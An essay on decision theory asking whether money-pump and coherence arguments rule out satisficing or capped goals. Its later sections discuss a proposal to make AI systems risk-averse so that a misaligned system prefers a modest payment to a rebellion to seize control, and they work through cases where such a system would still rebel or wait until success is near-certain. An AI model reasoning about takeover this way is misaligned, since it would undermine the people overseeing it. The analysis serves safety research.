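# Do coherence and money-pump arguments rule out bounded or satisficing goals?

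## Limited goals and the demand for coherence

In decision theory, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent should choose as if it were maximising expected utility, because otherwise it will in some situation accept a loss it could have avoided. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Someone who wants ten paperclips and has no use for an eleventh, or who takes the first flat that is good enough, does not seem to maximise anything. Whether coherence arguments count against such limited goals depends on what maximising expected utility commits an agent to, and on what the limit applies to, since writers have used "satisficing" for several different kinds of agent.

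### Preferences over lotteries

In this theory, an agent ranks lotteries. A lottery (philosophers also say "prospect") is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about its bank balance as well as its paperclips, both belong in the description.

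Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about such rankings. Gustafsson introduces each with an everyday preference that breaks it.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. A person who prefers neither the apple nor the orange, and yet is not indifferent between them, breaks this axiom.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Take a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but who likes three better than one.
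- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A gambler breaks it by preferring a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, while also preferring a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who will run no risk of death at all for the second bar, breaks it.

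The gambler's mistake is that no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $1 million has more than half the utility of $3 million, and the second implies that it has less than half.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that for an agent who obeys all four axioms the numbers always exist. The mathematician Lionel Levine, in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), gives the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. There is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome x, such that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

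Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of x in lottery L. The function is unique up to a change of scale and zero point: au + b serves as well as u for any positive a. Results of this kind go by the name of representation theorems, because they represent a ranking by a number. Nobody has to suppose that the agent does sums in its head. Its preferences merely have the same pattern as those of an agent that did.

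The theorem leaves the shape of u open, and this is its most important feature for limited goals. To measure an agent's utility for five paperclips, we can set the utility of none at 0 and the utility of ten at 1. The utility of five is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a sure five and a gamble that gives ten with probability p and none otherwise. If p is one half, five paperclips have utility 1/2. Another agent may need ten to finish a job and have no use for five, so for it five have utility 0. Both agents may be indifferent between ten and eleven, in which case eleven also has utility 1, and all of these preferences are consistent with the axioms.

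The converse of the theorem is easy to check. Take any function u, flat or steep, and rank lotteries by its average. Any two averages can be compared, which gives Completeness, and "at least as large as" is transitive, which gives Transitivity. Mixing the same third lottery into two others in equal proportion shrinks the gap between their averages but preserves their order, which gives Independence. Averages also change smoothly with the probabilities, which gives Continuity. So an agent whose utility stops rising at ten paperclips still maximises expected utility in the technical sense, because it maximises the average of u rather than the number of paperclips. Replacing u by au + b, with a positive, can change the ceiling's value but cannot remove it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes an expected-utility maximiser throughout and describes this assumption as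 "compatible with any ranking of final outcomes".

### Pumps, books and dominated strategies

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that violating them leads to losses. In Levine's version, an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way round the cycle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may favour agents that look like utility maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Writers use three terms for this sort of loss and often conflate them.

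A money pump is a known series of choices in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. A money-pump argument is directed at the agent's preferences.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives an example. You pay $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains today, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. Exactly one of them pays, so you have spent $1.10 to get $1. Each bet looks fair to someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and no rain a probability of 0.6, but those probabilities add up to more than 1. Dutch books therefore test an agent's beliefs. Gustafsson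 treats them as the branch of money-pump arguments that deals with probabilities, but a limited goal concerns what the agent wants, and an agent with coherent probabilities can have any goal.

A dominated strategy is a plan of choices that leads to one lottery when another available plan leads to a lottery the agent prefers. Any agent that is money-pumped has followed a dominated strategy, because it prefers what it had to the same thing minus a payment. But an agent can follow a dominated strategy without being money-pumped. For example, an agent that prefers ten paperclips to nine follows a dominated strategy if it passes up ten and ends up with nine, even though no one profits from its choice. Gustafsson does not treat every such case as proof of irrationality. He points out that in some infinite series of trades, even clearly rational preferences can lead an agent to less than it could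 have had.

Money-pump arguments assume that the agent minds losing money. Gustafsson notes in a footnote that money has no special tie to rationality, so freely losing it is not irrational if you do not prefer having more of it. This matters little for most people, but it may determine whether the arguments work against an agent that has its ten paperclips and wants nothing else.

### Simon's satisficer and the safety researchers'

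Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, brought the idea of settling for good enough into the theory of choice. He laid the groundwork in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a book on organisations, and set out a formal model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In 1956 he named the behaviour "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

Simon objected that economists credited people with knowledge and computing ability that nobody has. His paper replaces the finely graded utility of the textbooks with a pay-off of 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. A house seller might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory, which makes $15,000 the seller's aspiration level. Simon recognized the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that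 offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, or that the two-valued pay-off may adequately approximate a smoother one in which each extra dollar counts for less.

Settling for a good option can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried. The paper also contains two ideas that later writers would treat as satisficing in their own right. The first is that when options come up in sequence, the chooser takes the first satisfactory one. The second is that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

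Simon's house-seller would be delighted with $25,000. Simon's appendix shows that a seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could work out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the price the seller can expect from waiting. The ordinary seller lacks that information, and instead starts with a high price and adjusts it. The seller's knowledge and ability to compute are limited, but the seller's desires may not be. In contrast, *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a study in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), treats satisficing as more than an approximation to optimising that needs less computation. In that study, the agent's target is a range of acceptable outcomes, and reaching the range changes what the agent does.

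Writers on AI safety wanted to limit an AI's goals. Their standard worry was that a machine maximising some quantity, such as paperclips, would have a use for all available matter and energy. A machine that stopped once it had enough seemed safer. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having built ten. As the title suggests, Armstrong doubted that such an agent would be safe.

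Commenters on the post had different agents in mind. One compared two ways of placing a cap at nine paperclips. Suppose an action has a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none. The expected number of paperclips is ten, so an agent that caps the expectation is satisfied. An agent that caps the count in each outcome before averaging assigns the gamble almost no value and turns it down. Another commenter proposed a utility of 1 above the target and 0 below it. A third observed that the definition of a satisficer does not determine which option it picks when two both pass.

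### Seven agents that want ten paperclips

At least seven kinds of agent share the name. We can see how they differ by offering each the same four options: nine paperclips for certain, ten for certain, a thousand for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of a hundred and none.

| Formulation | How the agent chooses | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with a ceiling | Each paperclip up to the tenth adds the same utility; further ones add none. It maximises the average. | The ten or the thousand |
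| Step utility | Ten or more has utility 1, fewer has utility 0. It maximises the average. | The ten or the thousand |
| Threshold rule | Any lottery with an expected count of at least ten is acceptable, and all acceptable lotteries are equally choiceworthy. | The ten, the thousand or the gamble |
| First acceptable option | It examines options in turn and stops at the first that is sure to yield ten. | The ten or the thousand, whichever it meets first |
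| Random choice among good options | It ranks the options by expected count and draws at random from, say, the best half. | The thousand or the gamble |
| Moving aspiration level | It begins by asking for ten, then asks for more after easy success and less after failure. | The ten today, perhaps not tomorrow |
| Capped first goal with a second goal behind it | It secures ten as surely as it can, and breaks ties by using as little wire as possible. | The ten |

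The ceiling and the step agree on this menu, but they lead to different choices once the ten and the thousand are removed. With a ceiling, nine paperclips have utility 9 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so the agent takes the nine. With a step, nine paperclips have utility 0 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1/2, so the agent gambles. The expected value of an exact step is the probability that the outcome lands above it. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) use this fact in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* to express Simon's aspiration level mathematically.

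The threshold rule accepts the gamble because its limit applies after averaging over the outcomes, so a hundred paperclips in the lucky case make up for none in the unlucky one. Armstrong's readers were divided over this point. The phrase "equally choiceworthy" is also ambiguous. The agent might be indifferent between the ten and the thousand, as it might be between two identical coins, or it might have no view on how they compare, like the person with the apple and the orange. Completeness allows indifference but rules out having no view.

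Only the ceiling and the step come with a utility function whose average the agent maximises, so they satisfy the four axioms by the converse of the theorem. The others have to be checked one by one. The agent that saves wire has a clear ranking, but it won't accept even a tiny extra risk of missing the tenth paperclip, however much wire that would save, as in the example of the candy bars and sudden death. The agent with a moving aspiration level is harder to test because its ranking keeps changing.

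Agents with limited goals differ in whether an exploiter could take all their money, and in whether they would thereby lose anything they value. Arguments that infer from coherence that an AI system will seek power depend on both points. For example, an agent with a threshold rule may hand over a dollar and still be comfortably above its threshold, and it is far from clear whether it wanted to keep that dollar.

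## How a money pump works and what it assumes the agent wants

The pump against cyclic preferences shows where a money-pump argument assumes that the agent minds a loss. It is the best-known money pump, and Gustafsson reuses most of its premises in his arguments for the four axioms.

### Three trades with a dean

The philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published the first example in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it. A university has offered you a full professorship (A) at $5,000 a year. The dean could instead give you an associate professorship (B) at $5,500 or an assistant professorship (C) at $6,000. You prefer A to B and B to C, because you would give up $500 to be one rank higher. But you prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up even for two ranks.

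The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. You pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. You now hold the contract you started with and have lost $60, and the dean can begin again. A single payment is enough to leave you worse off. Suppose A⁻ is contract A minus a sum small enough that you still prefer A⁻ to B. The dean can make the first two swaps free and charge only for the third, so you finish with A⁻ when you could have kept A.

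Someone who falls for this looks at one swap at a time. But a money-pump argument assumes that you know the whole series in advance, so you can work backwards from the last choice (backward induction). At the third swap you would pay, since you prefer A⁻ to B. Accepting the second swap therefore leads to A⁻, while refusing it leaves you with C. You prefer C, so you would refuse. Accepting the first swap therefore leads to C, which you prefer to A. So you accept the first swap, refuse the second and become an assistant professor without paying the dean anything, even though your preferences are still cyclic.

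### Paying before the trades begin

In *Money pump with foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000) found a pump that works even on people who use backward induction, reasoning from their last possible choice back to their first. The exploiter repeats any offer you refuse, up to a total of three offers. The pump's weakness is that you have to predict what you would do after choices that are irrational by backward induction, and someone who has just chosen irrationally has less reason to expect their next choice to be sensible.

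Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by putting the payment first. You start with A, and the exploiter announces three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

1. Pay a small sum and keep A, which leaves you with A⁻.
2. If you refuse that, swap A for B.
3. If you refuse that too, swap A for C.

At the last offer, you would swap A for C because you prefer C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and you would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ now and B later, and you take A⁻. In this argument, called the Upfront Money Pump, you pay to keep A when you could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

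Here you need to trust yourself to think clearly only after reasonable choices. Suppose it were reasonable to refuse both the first offer and the second. You would still be thinking clearly at the third, and would take C. But you prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer was a mistake. Now suppose it were reasonable to refuse only the first. You would then take B. But you prefer A⁻ to B, so refusing the first offer was a mistake.

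The loss can be as large as the exploiter likes, as long as a one-cent difference never reverses your preference between neighbouring options in the cycle. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz lengthen the series of offers, making each one cent more expensive than the next, until the first offer costs $1,000,000.02 and you still accept it.

Paying at the first offer is sensible if you have these preferences. Gustafsson agrees, but his argument is against the preferences themselves. You could have A by refusing three times, and the only reason you don't is that you know you wouldn't refuse every time.

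### What the argument takes for granted

Gustafsson is unusually careful to state his premises. For cyclic preferences they come to roughly the following.

- You know the whole set-up in advance, and your preferences stay the same throughout.
- At each choice, only what you can still reach matters. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability, after the branching diagrams that philosophers draw of such problems.
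- At any point that you could reach without a mistake, you reason backwards and trust yourself to go on doing so.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly, in some currency you care about, for what you could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would force you into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
- If you strictly prefer one thing to another, you prefer it by some margin, and would pay at least a little for it.

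Because the premise is about possible situations, it doesn't matter that you will probably never meet such a dean. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. By contrast, the argument that competition weeds out incoherent agents works only if those agents actually meet exploiters.

### Sticking to a plan

Critics mostly object to Decision-Tree Separability. In the forum thread *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a reader of Gustafsson's book imagines someone with cyclic tastes in pizza toppings who considers the whole series of trades, picks an outcome in which they haven't been pumped, and refuses every trade that leads elsewhere. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen developed the theory in the 1980s. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A.

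*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay defending agents that break Independence, argues that a pump depends on the agent changing course halfway, so an agent that carries out its original plan can't be exploited this way. The essay admits that the agent may then take a step that looks bad given its remaining options. It compares this to honouring a commitment that was worth making but has become burdensome.

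Gustafsson replies by asking what goes on in such an agent when it is time to refuse C. He finds six accounts of this in the literature and rejects them all.

On the simplest account, you prefer C and refuse it anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since your preferences are supposed to cover everything you care about. On a second account, adopting the plan changes your preferences, so that you no longer want C. You then escape by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument is meant to show you should do. On a third, adopting the plan makes you unable to deviate, as when Odysseus has himself tied to the mast. But tying yourself down is an extra option that the original problem did not include, and an exploiter who allows it can charge you for it.

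You might have a second-order preference for being steadfast, but Gustafsson counts any such preference among your ordinary ones. You could also describe the outcomes more finely, so that at the last offer you choose between "A, having kept to my plan" and "C, having broken it", and you might prefer the former. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that with fine enough descriptions, any preferences can fit the axioms, so expected utility theory rules out none. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it does here, because having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it, and a missed chance to have A for free is a sunk cost.

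On the remaining account, you keep to your plan unless you prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help in the Upfront Money Pump, because you prefer C at the last offer. It could help an agent who is often indifferent between options, or whose preferences don't rank every pair of options.

The agent's memory matters little here. Gustafsson pointed out in a forum reply to a similar proposal that an agent may remember it could have had A, but that this fact gives it no reason to act differently now.

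These replies concern what is rational and don't settle whether a resolute agent loses money. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, and argues only that rationality does not require anyone to be one. The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes the same distinction about his own rule, under which people avoid, if they can, any option that may lead to an outcome they would not have chosen from all the possible outcomes. He points out that people with cyclic preferences who follow the rule escape the Upfront Money Pump, even if they are irrational by backward induction. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question. He also builds a pump out of gambles in which every option leads to such an outcome, so people cannot escape it by following the rule.

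Gustafsson's reply to the fine-grained account is hard to combine with the usual defence of odd but limited goals. The reply restricts what an agent may reasonably want, which he acknowledges is a departure from purely formal decision theory. The usual defence of wanting exactly ten paperclips is that the axioms leave the utility function open. Anyone who relies on that defence will find it hard to explain why an agent may not also want to keep to its plans.

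### The margin and the ten-paperclip agent

The premise about margins decides whether the agent loses anything. Gustafsson calls something a souring of X if it is just like X except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. Contract A minus a dollar is a souring of A for anyone who cares about money. The premise, which he names Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, states that if an agent prefers X to Y, then there is a souring X⁻ such that

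X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y,

where ≻ means "is preferred to". In the Upfront Money Pump, this is what guarantees that A⁻ exists. Without it, an agent could escape by preferring never to pay for anything. Despite the name, the premise is distinct from the Continuity axiom, which is about mixing outcomes in different probabilities. This one is about making an outcome slightly worse.

The step-utility agent cares only about whether it has at least ten paperclips. It therefore sees just two outcomes, "met" and "missed", and prefers "met". The premise requires a souring of "met" that is still better than "missed". But the only way to make "met" worse for this agent is to leave it with fewer than ten paperclips, which is "missed". Ten paperclips and an empty bank account is not a souring, because the agent doesn't mind an empty bank account.

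So the agent violates the premise, even though it maximises expected utility and satisfies all four axioms. Gustafsson classes the premise as a requirement of rationality. If he is right, some expected-utility maximisers are irrational, which is awkward for a premise meant to support expected utility theory. It seems better to read the premise as a claim about what agents typically want.

The limit on the goal is only part of the problem. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and counts only whole ones, has the same problem with ten and nine, because no outcome is worse than ten but better than nine. Gustafsson notes that his premise rules out caring only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin. The maximiser can at least use nine as a souring between ten and eight, but the step-utility agent has no souring between any two outcomes.

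For such cases, Gustafsson offers a weaker premise. If an agent prefers X to Y, then there is some gamble between X and a souring of X that it also prefers to Y. The step-utility agent satisfies this premise when X is a sure success, because a 99% chance of ten paperclips is better than certain failure. The exploiter then collects only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

Even the weaker premise fails once success is uncertain. Let X be an 80% chance of ten paperclips and Y a 50% chance. A souring of X has to be worse in every outcome, but in the outcomes where the agent already misses its goal, nothing could be worse for it. An exploiter could cut the chance of success from 80% to 79%, and the agent would mind that, but neither premise describes this kind of loss. The step-utility agent values the probability of reaching ten, so dollars matter to it as long as they might help buy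 a missing paperclip. Once it is certain of having ten for good, they are worth nothing to it.

A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences only if the agent cares about what it pays with. Suppose an agent cares only about the colour of a lamp, and prefers red to green, green to blue, and blue to red. An exploiter can charge it a dollar for each change of colour until its money runs out. The agent ends with a red lamp, as it began, and is no worse off by its own preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum essay, counts a strategy as dominated only if it is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about. The lamp agent's loss of dollars does not meet that test. Its preferences may still seem absurd, but the money pump does not show that they are.

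Hardly any real agent cares about only one thing. People who want one thing very much also care about their time or their savings, and a money pump can take any of these from them. Suppose that the paperclip agent adds 0.0001 to its utility for every dollar it holds, and that it never holds more than $100. Ten paperclips with $99 is now slightly worse than ten with $100, and far better than nine with $100, so it is the kind of souring the pump needs. The extra concern can be weak, or even just a tie-breaker, though a tie-breaker raises a separate problem with Continuity. It can also be limited, with each dollar worth less than the last, as long as every dollar that changes hands is worth something.

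I find no flaw in this as a reply about people.

But that makes it a claim about what agents happen to want, and none of the four axioms implies it. An agent with a second concern is also no longer the pure step-utility agent, and its losses to a pump are losses in terms of that second concern.

### Losses that preferences require and losses they allow

In the Upfront Money Pump, your preferences require you to take the losing step. Gustafsson calls such a pump forcing. In a non-forcing pump, every step toward the loss is rationally permitted, but at one or more steps, so is a different choice.

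The original three trades become a non-forcing pump against a slightly different candidate, who considers all the possible endings (A, A⁻, B and C) and plans for an acceptable one without asking whether they will follow the plan. Cyclic preferences leave no best ending, so the candidate uses a more lenient rule, which discards an ending only if some other ending is preferred both to it and to everything it beats. The rule discards A⁻, because A is preferred to A⁻ and also to B, the only ending that A⁻ beats. It allows the other three, so the candidate may plan for B and accept two swaps to get it. But when the dean offers A⁻ for B, A is no longer available, and the candidate pays. The candidate could have planned to keep A instead and lost nothing.

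With a non-forcing pump, the exploiter may give the agent B in exchange for A and never receive a payment. Gustafsson notes that the agent may also be able to block such a pump by adopting an additional rule that does not conflict with its preferences, whereas the only way out of a forcing pump is to reject one of the premises or change the preferences.

This distinction matters for limited goals because they produce so many ties. A step-utility agent that wants only ten paperclips and has a thousand is indifferent between keeping the spare 990 and giving them away. If someone asks for them one at a time, its preferences allow it either to hand over every one or to refuse. It loses nothing by its own standards until a request would leave it with nine, and it must refuse that request. If it cares even slightly about the spares, it is no longer indifferent and refuses from the start.

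## Utilities with a ceiling and all-or-nothing goals

A money pump exploits preferences that break one of the four axioms, but a limited goal need not break any of them. By the converse of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent that maximises the expected value of a function obeys all four. The function can level off at ten paperclips, jump from 0 to 1 at the tenth, or keep rising, because the proof doesn't depend on its shape.

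### Why the shape makes no difference

The expected utility of a lottery L is V(L) = Σ L(x)·u(x). Ranking lotteries by V satisfies Completeness and Transitivity because the values of V are real numbers.

For Independence, mix L with a third lottery N, so that the agent gets L with probability p and N with probability 1 − p. Outcome x now has probability pL(x) + (1 − p)N(x), and averaging u with these probabilities gives

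V(pL + (1 − p)N) = pV(L) + (1 − p)V(N).

Mathematicians call this linearity in the probabilities. Mixing M with N gives the same expression with V(M) in place of V(L). Subtract one from the other and N drops out:

V(pL + (1 − p)N) − V(pM + (1 − p)N) = p[V(L) − V(M)].

Since p is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the mixtures are ranked in the same order as L and M. Suppose a step-utility agent prefers an 80% chance of ten paperclips to a 50% chance. If a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets to play, the chances fall to 40% and 25%, which halves the gap but leaves the order unchanged.

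For Continuity, suppose V(L) > V(M) > V(N). A mixture that gives L with probability p and N otherwise is better than M when p exceeds

[V(M) − V(N)] / [V(L) − V(N)],

and worse than M when p is smaller. This fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there are mixtures of both kinds. The sudden jump in a step utility may look like a breach of the axiom. But Continuity varies the probabilities and leaves the outcomes alone, and a chance of success can change smoothly even if the agent can only succeed or fail.

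It also follows that nobody can pump such an agent in a finite series of trades. Suppose it holds A and could keep it by refusing every offer. Working back from the last offer, it accepts only if accepting leads to at least as high an average as refusing, and refusing always leaves it with at least V(A). So its choices never lead to A⁻, which it values less than A. Tied options have the same average, so non-forcing pumps fail too.

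### Aiming at an uncertain target

The step-utility agent maximises its chance of having at least ten paperclips. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) extended this description to other expected-utility maximisers by making the target uncertain.

Suppose an agent needs a certain number of paperclips, T, but doesn't know what the number is. Let U(x) be the probability that x paperclips are enough, that is, the probability that T is at most x. If T is independent of the lottery, the chance that the lottery meets the target is

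Σ L(x)·U(x),

which is the formula for expected utility. The argument also works in reverse. Take any utility function with a highest and a lowest value, list the outcomes from worst to best, and rescale the function to run from 0 to 1. Apart from a technical condition about jumps, it now has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no greater than x. So some random target fits it.

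The agent for which each paperclip up to the tenth adds the same utility behaves as if its target were equally likely to be any whole number from one to ten. Nine paperclips therefore have a 90% chance of being enough, and the agent takes them over an even chance of a hundred or none. The step-utility agent behaves as if its target were certain to be ten, so it gambles because nine paperclips have no chance of being enough.

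Other shapes fall between these two. If the agent thinks the target is probably close to ten but might be eight or twelve, its utility rises slowly at first, then steeply around ten, then slowly again. If it thinks the target is probably low, the first few paperclips matter most and the agent avoids risks.

The outcomes have to be ranked by the agent's own preferences. An agent that wants exactly ten paperclips and dislikes having more would rank eleven below ten, and the target would then be a position in that ranking.

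Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a similar result for the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which uses the agent's own probabilities. They conclude that no one could tell from an agent's choices whether it is maximising expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target. They also distinguish having a target from satisficing. Simon's satisficer takes the first action that meets its target, whereas their agent is still a maximiser, because it looks for the action most likely to meet its target.

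The equivalence depends on the target being independent of the lottery. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target return is higher when inflation is high. A 5% return is then less likely to meet the target in a year of high inflation than in a year of low inflation, so a single utility for "5%" can't represent both cases. An agent that raises its target whenever it sees an attractive option has a similar problem.

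It is less clear what the target represents. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it might be what the agent could get by walking away, a minimum the agent is unsure of, or what someone in its position could fairly expect, but they admit that none of these interpretations fully convinces them. The mathematical result doesn't depend on any of them, because it shows only that the agent chooses as if it had a target.

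The axioms in Castagnoli and Li Calzi's appendix include a stronger form of Continuity, under which outcomes that are very close together must have nearly the same utility. This rules out a sudden jump on a continuous scale such as metres of wire, where 9.999 metres would have utility 0 and ten metres would have utility 1. It doesn't affect paperclips, because they come in whole numbers. The usual Continuity axiom allows the jump in both cases.

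### The $394 example

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, puts a utility with a ceiling to practical use. They propose training AI systems to be averse to risk where money and computing power are concerned. A system that turned out to have the wrong goals would then prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to seize control. Their main example is the function

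u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. The function starts at 0 and climbs towards a ceiling of 1 that it never quite reaches. The first $100 takes it to 0.63 and the second to 0.86.

Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, that success brings any sum you like, and that failure leaves the system with nothing. Because of the ceiling, the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5. Now suppose that people promise the system x dollars for cooperating, and that it thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

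0.51 × [1 − exp(−0.01x)] > 0.5.

This simplifies to exp(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x has to exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. With an offer of $394, the system cooperates even if the prize for rebelling is the whole universe.

The utility function can be read as the cumulative distribution of a random target that averages $100, so the utility of an amount is the probability that it meets the target. Unlimited wealth is certain to meet the target, so a rebellion with a 50% chance of success meets it half the time. A payment of $394 meets it about 98.1% of the time, so a 51% chance of that payment meets it slightly more than half the time.

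More generally, if the system expects payment with probability p and success with probability q, the payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[p / (p − q)],

where α is the coefficient in the exponent, here 0.01. Against a 50% chance of success, a 60% chance of payment brings the price down to about $179, while a 50.1% chance raises it to about $622. If payment is no more likely than success, no offer is certain to be enough. An agent without a ceiling would be harder to buy off, because some prize would always be large enough to make it rebel.

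With α at 0.000001, the payment rises to $3.94 million, though Forethought argues that even this could be worth paying for very capable labour. A system with this α is close to neutral about small risks. For example, it is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. If α is above about 0.07, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

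A function of this form has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding the same amount to every outcome never changes the agent's choices. An extra b dollars multiplies every exp(−αw) by exp(−αb), which leaves the ranking unchanged. The agent is therefore as cautious with $1 million in the bank as with $1. In terms of targets, if the agent learned that $1,000 had not been enough, the sum still missing would again average $100. Castagnoli and Li Calzi connect this risk attitude with having no information about where the target lies.

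### Would such an agent reconsider?

Few people would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning everything, and Forethought concedes that the preference seems unwise. But Thornley and MacAskill say the usual arguments give even a sophisticated system no reason to abandon this preference. The system satisfies all four axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work against it, and Dutch books don't either if its probabilities are coherent.

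Another argument is that an agent that looks at its life as a whole should, it seems, take almost every favourable bet, as a risk-neutral agent would. Each decision is one of very many, and over a long series of independent bets the average result is very likely to be close to the expected one. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, concludes that such arguments do not defeat the theories they are aimed at. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, had already criticised people who refuse a single favourable bet but accept a long enough series of them, which he called a fallacy of large numbers.

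With constant absolute risk aversion, the reply to the long-run argument is that an agent that dislikes each bet in an independent series also dislikes the whole series. The agent dislikes a bet X exactly when the average of exp(−αX) is above 1. For independent bets X and Y, the average of exp(−α(X + Y)) is the product of the averages of exp(−αX) and exp(−αY), and a product of numbers above 1 is also above 1.

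Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 is offered a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. The average is about 1.43, so the agent declines. A hundred such tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and about one chance in 2,300 of losing money. The agent declines those too, even if it has millions in the bank. Its choices are consistent, but most people would think it was making a mistake.

Another version of the argument replaces the series with many copies of one agent, each facing its own bet. With most kinds of risk aversion, every copy might prefer that they all gamble rather than that none do, so they might all agree to gamble. The same multiplication prevents this agreement, because winnings independent of a copy's own bet don't change its preferences.

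Forethought takes these results to suggest that the preferences are stable under reflection. The results do show that several well-known arguments do not work against this agent, but it might still change its mind for other reasons, for instance if it gave weight to the thought that refusing the hundred tosses is foolish. Real systems could only approximate the function, which might also expose them to money pumps. Thornley and MacAskill answer that limited computing power would expose a system to money pumps whatever it preferred, so it would gain nothing by giving up these preferences.

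Other objections concern how the function behaves outside the simple example. One is that it has a ceiling but no floor. Forethought imagines a system that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, where w is now the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of about −485 million. To avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome, the system would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips. It might also rebel to prevent it.

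Suppose there is an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, which a successful rebellion would prevent and a payment would soften. Rebelling then leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe and cooperating leaves 9.8%, so the system still cooperates, but by a very small margin. This answer works only if a few hundred dollars can buy some relief during a catastrophe. Setting a lower bound on the utility would reduce the worry, but the agent would no longer have constant absolute risk aversion over unlimited losses.

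Control of the world might also make the future more predictable, which a risk-averse system would like. Forethought calculates that this adds very little to the required payment. If a successful rebellion would yield only 1,000 paperclips, the payment rises from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18, however unpredictable the future would be without a takeover.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that if risk-averse systems rebel only when they are nearly sure to win, people will not see the failed attempts that could have alerted them. The reply was that a system which reveals its bad intentions in return for payment warns people without doing the damage. That may be true, but a paid confession could easily persuade fewer people than a failed rebellion would.

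A more serious difficulty for limited goals in general is that an agent's utility for dollars depends on what dollars can buy. Suppose a step-utility agent has no paperclips and needs a $1,000 machine to make the ten it wants. A payment of $394 is useless to it, while a rebellion gives it a 50% chance of success. It would still rebel, so a limit on what an agent ultimately wants does not by itself make the agent cautious with money.

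### Twelve paperclips when ten are enough

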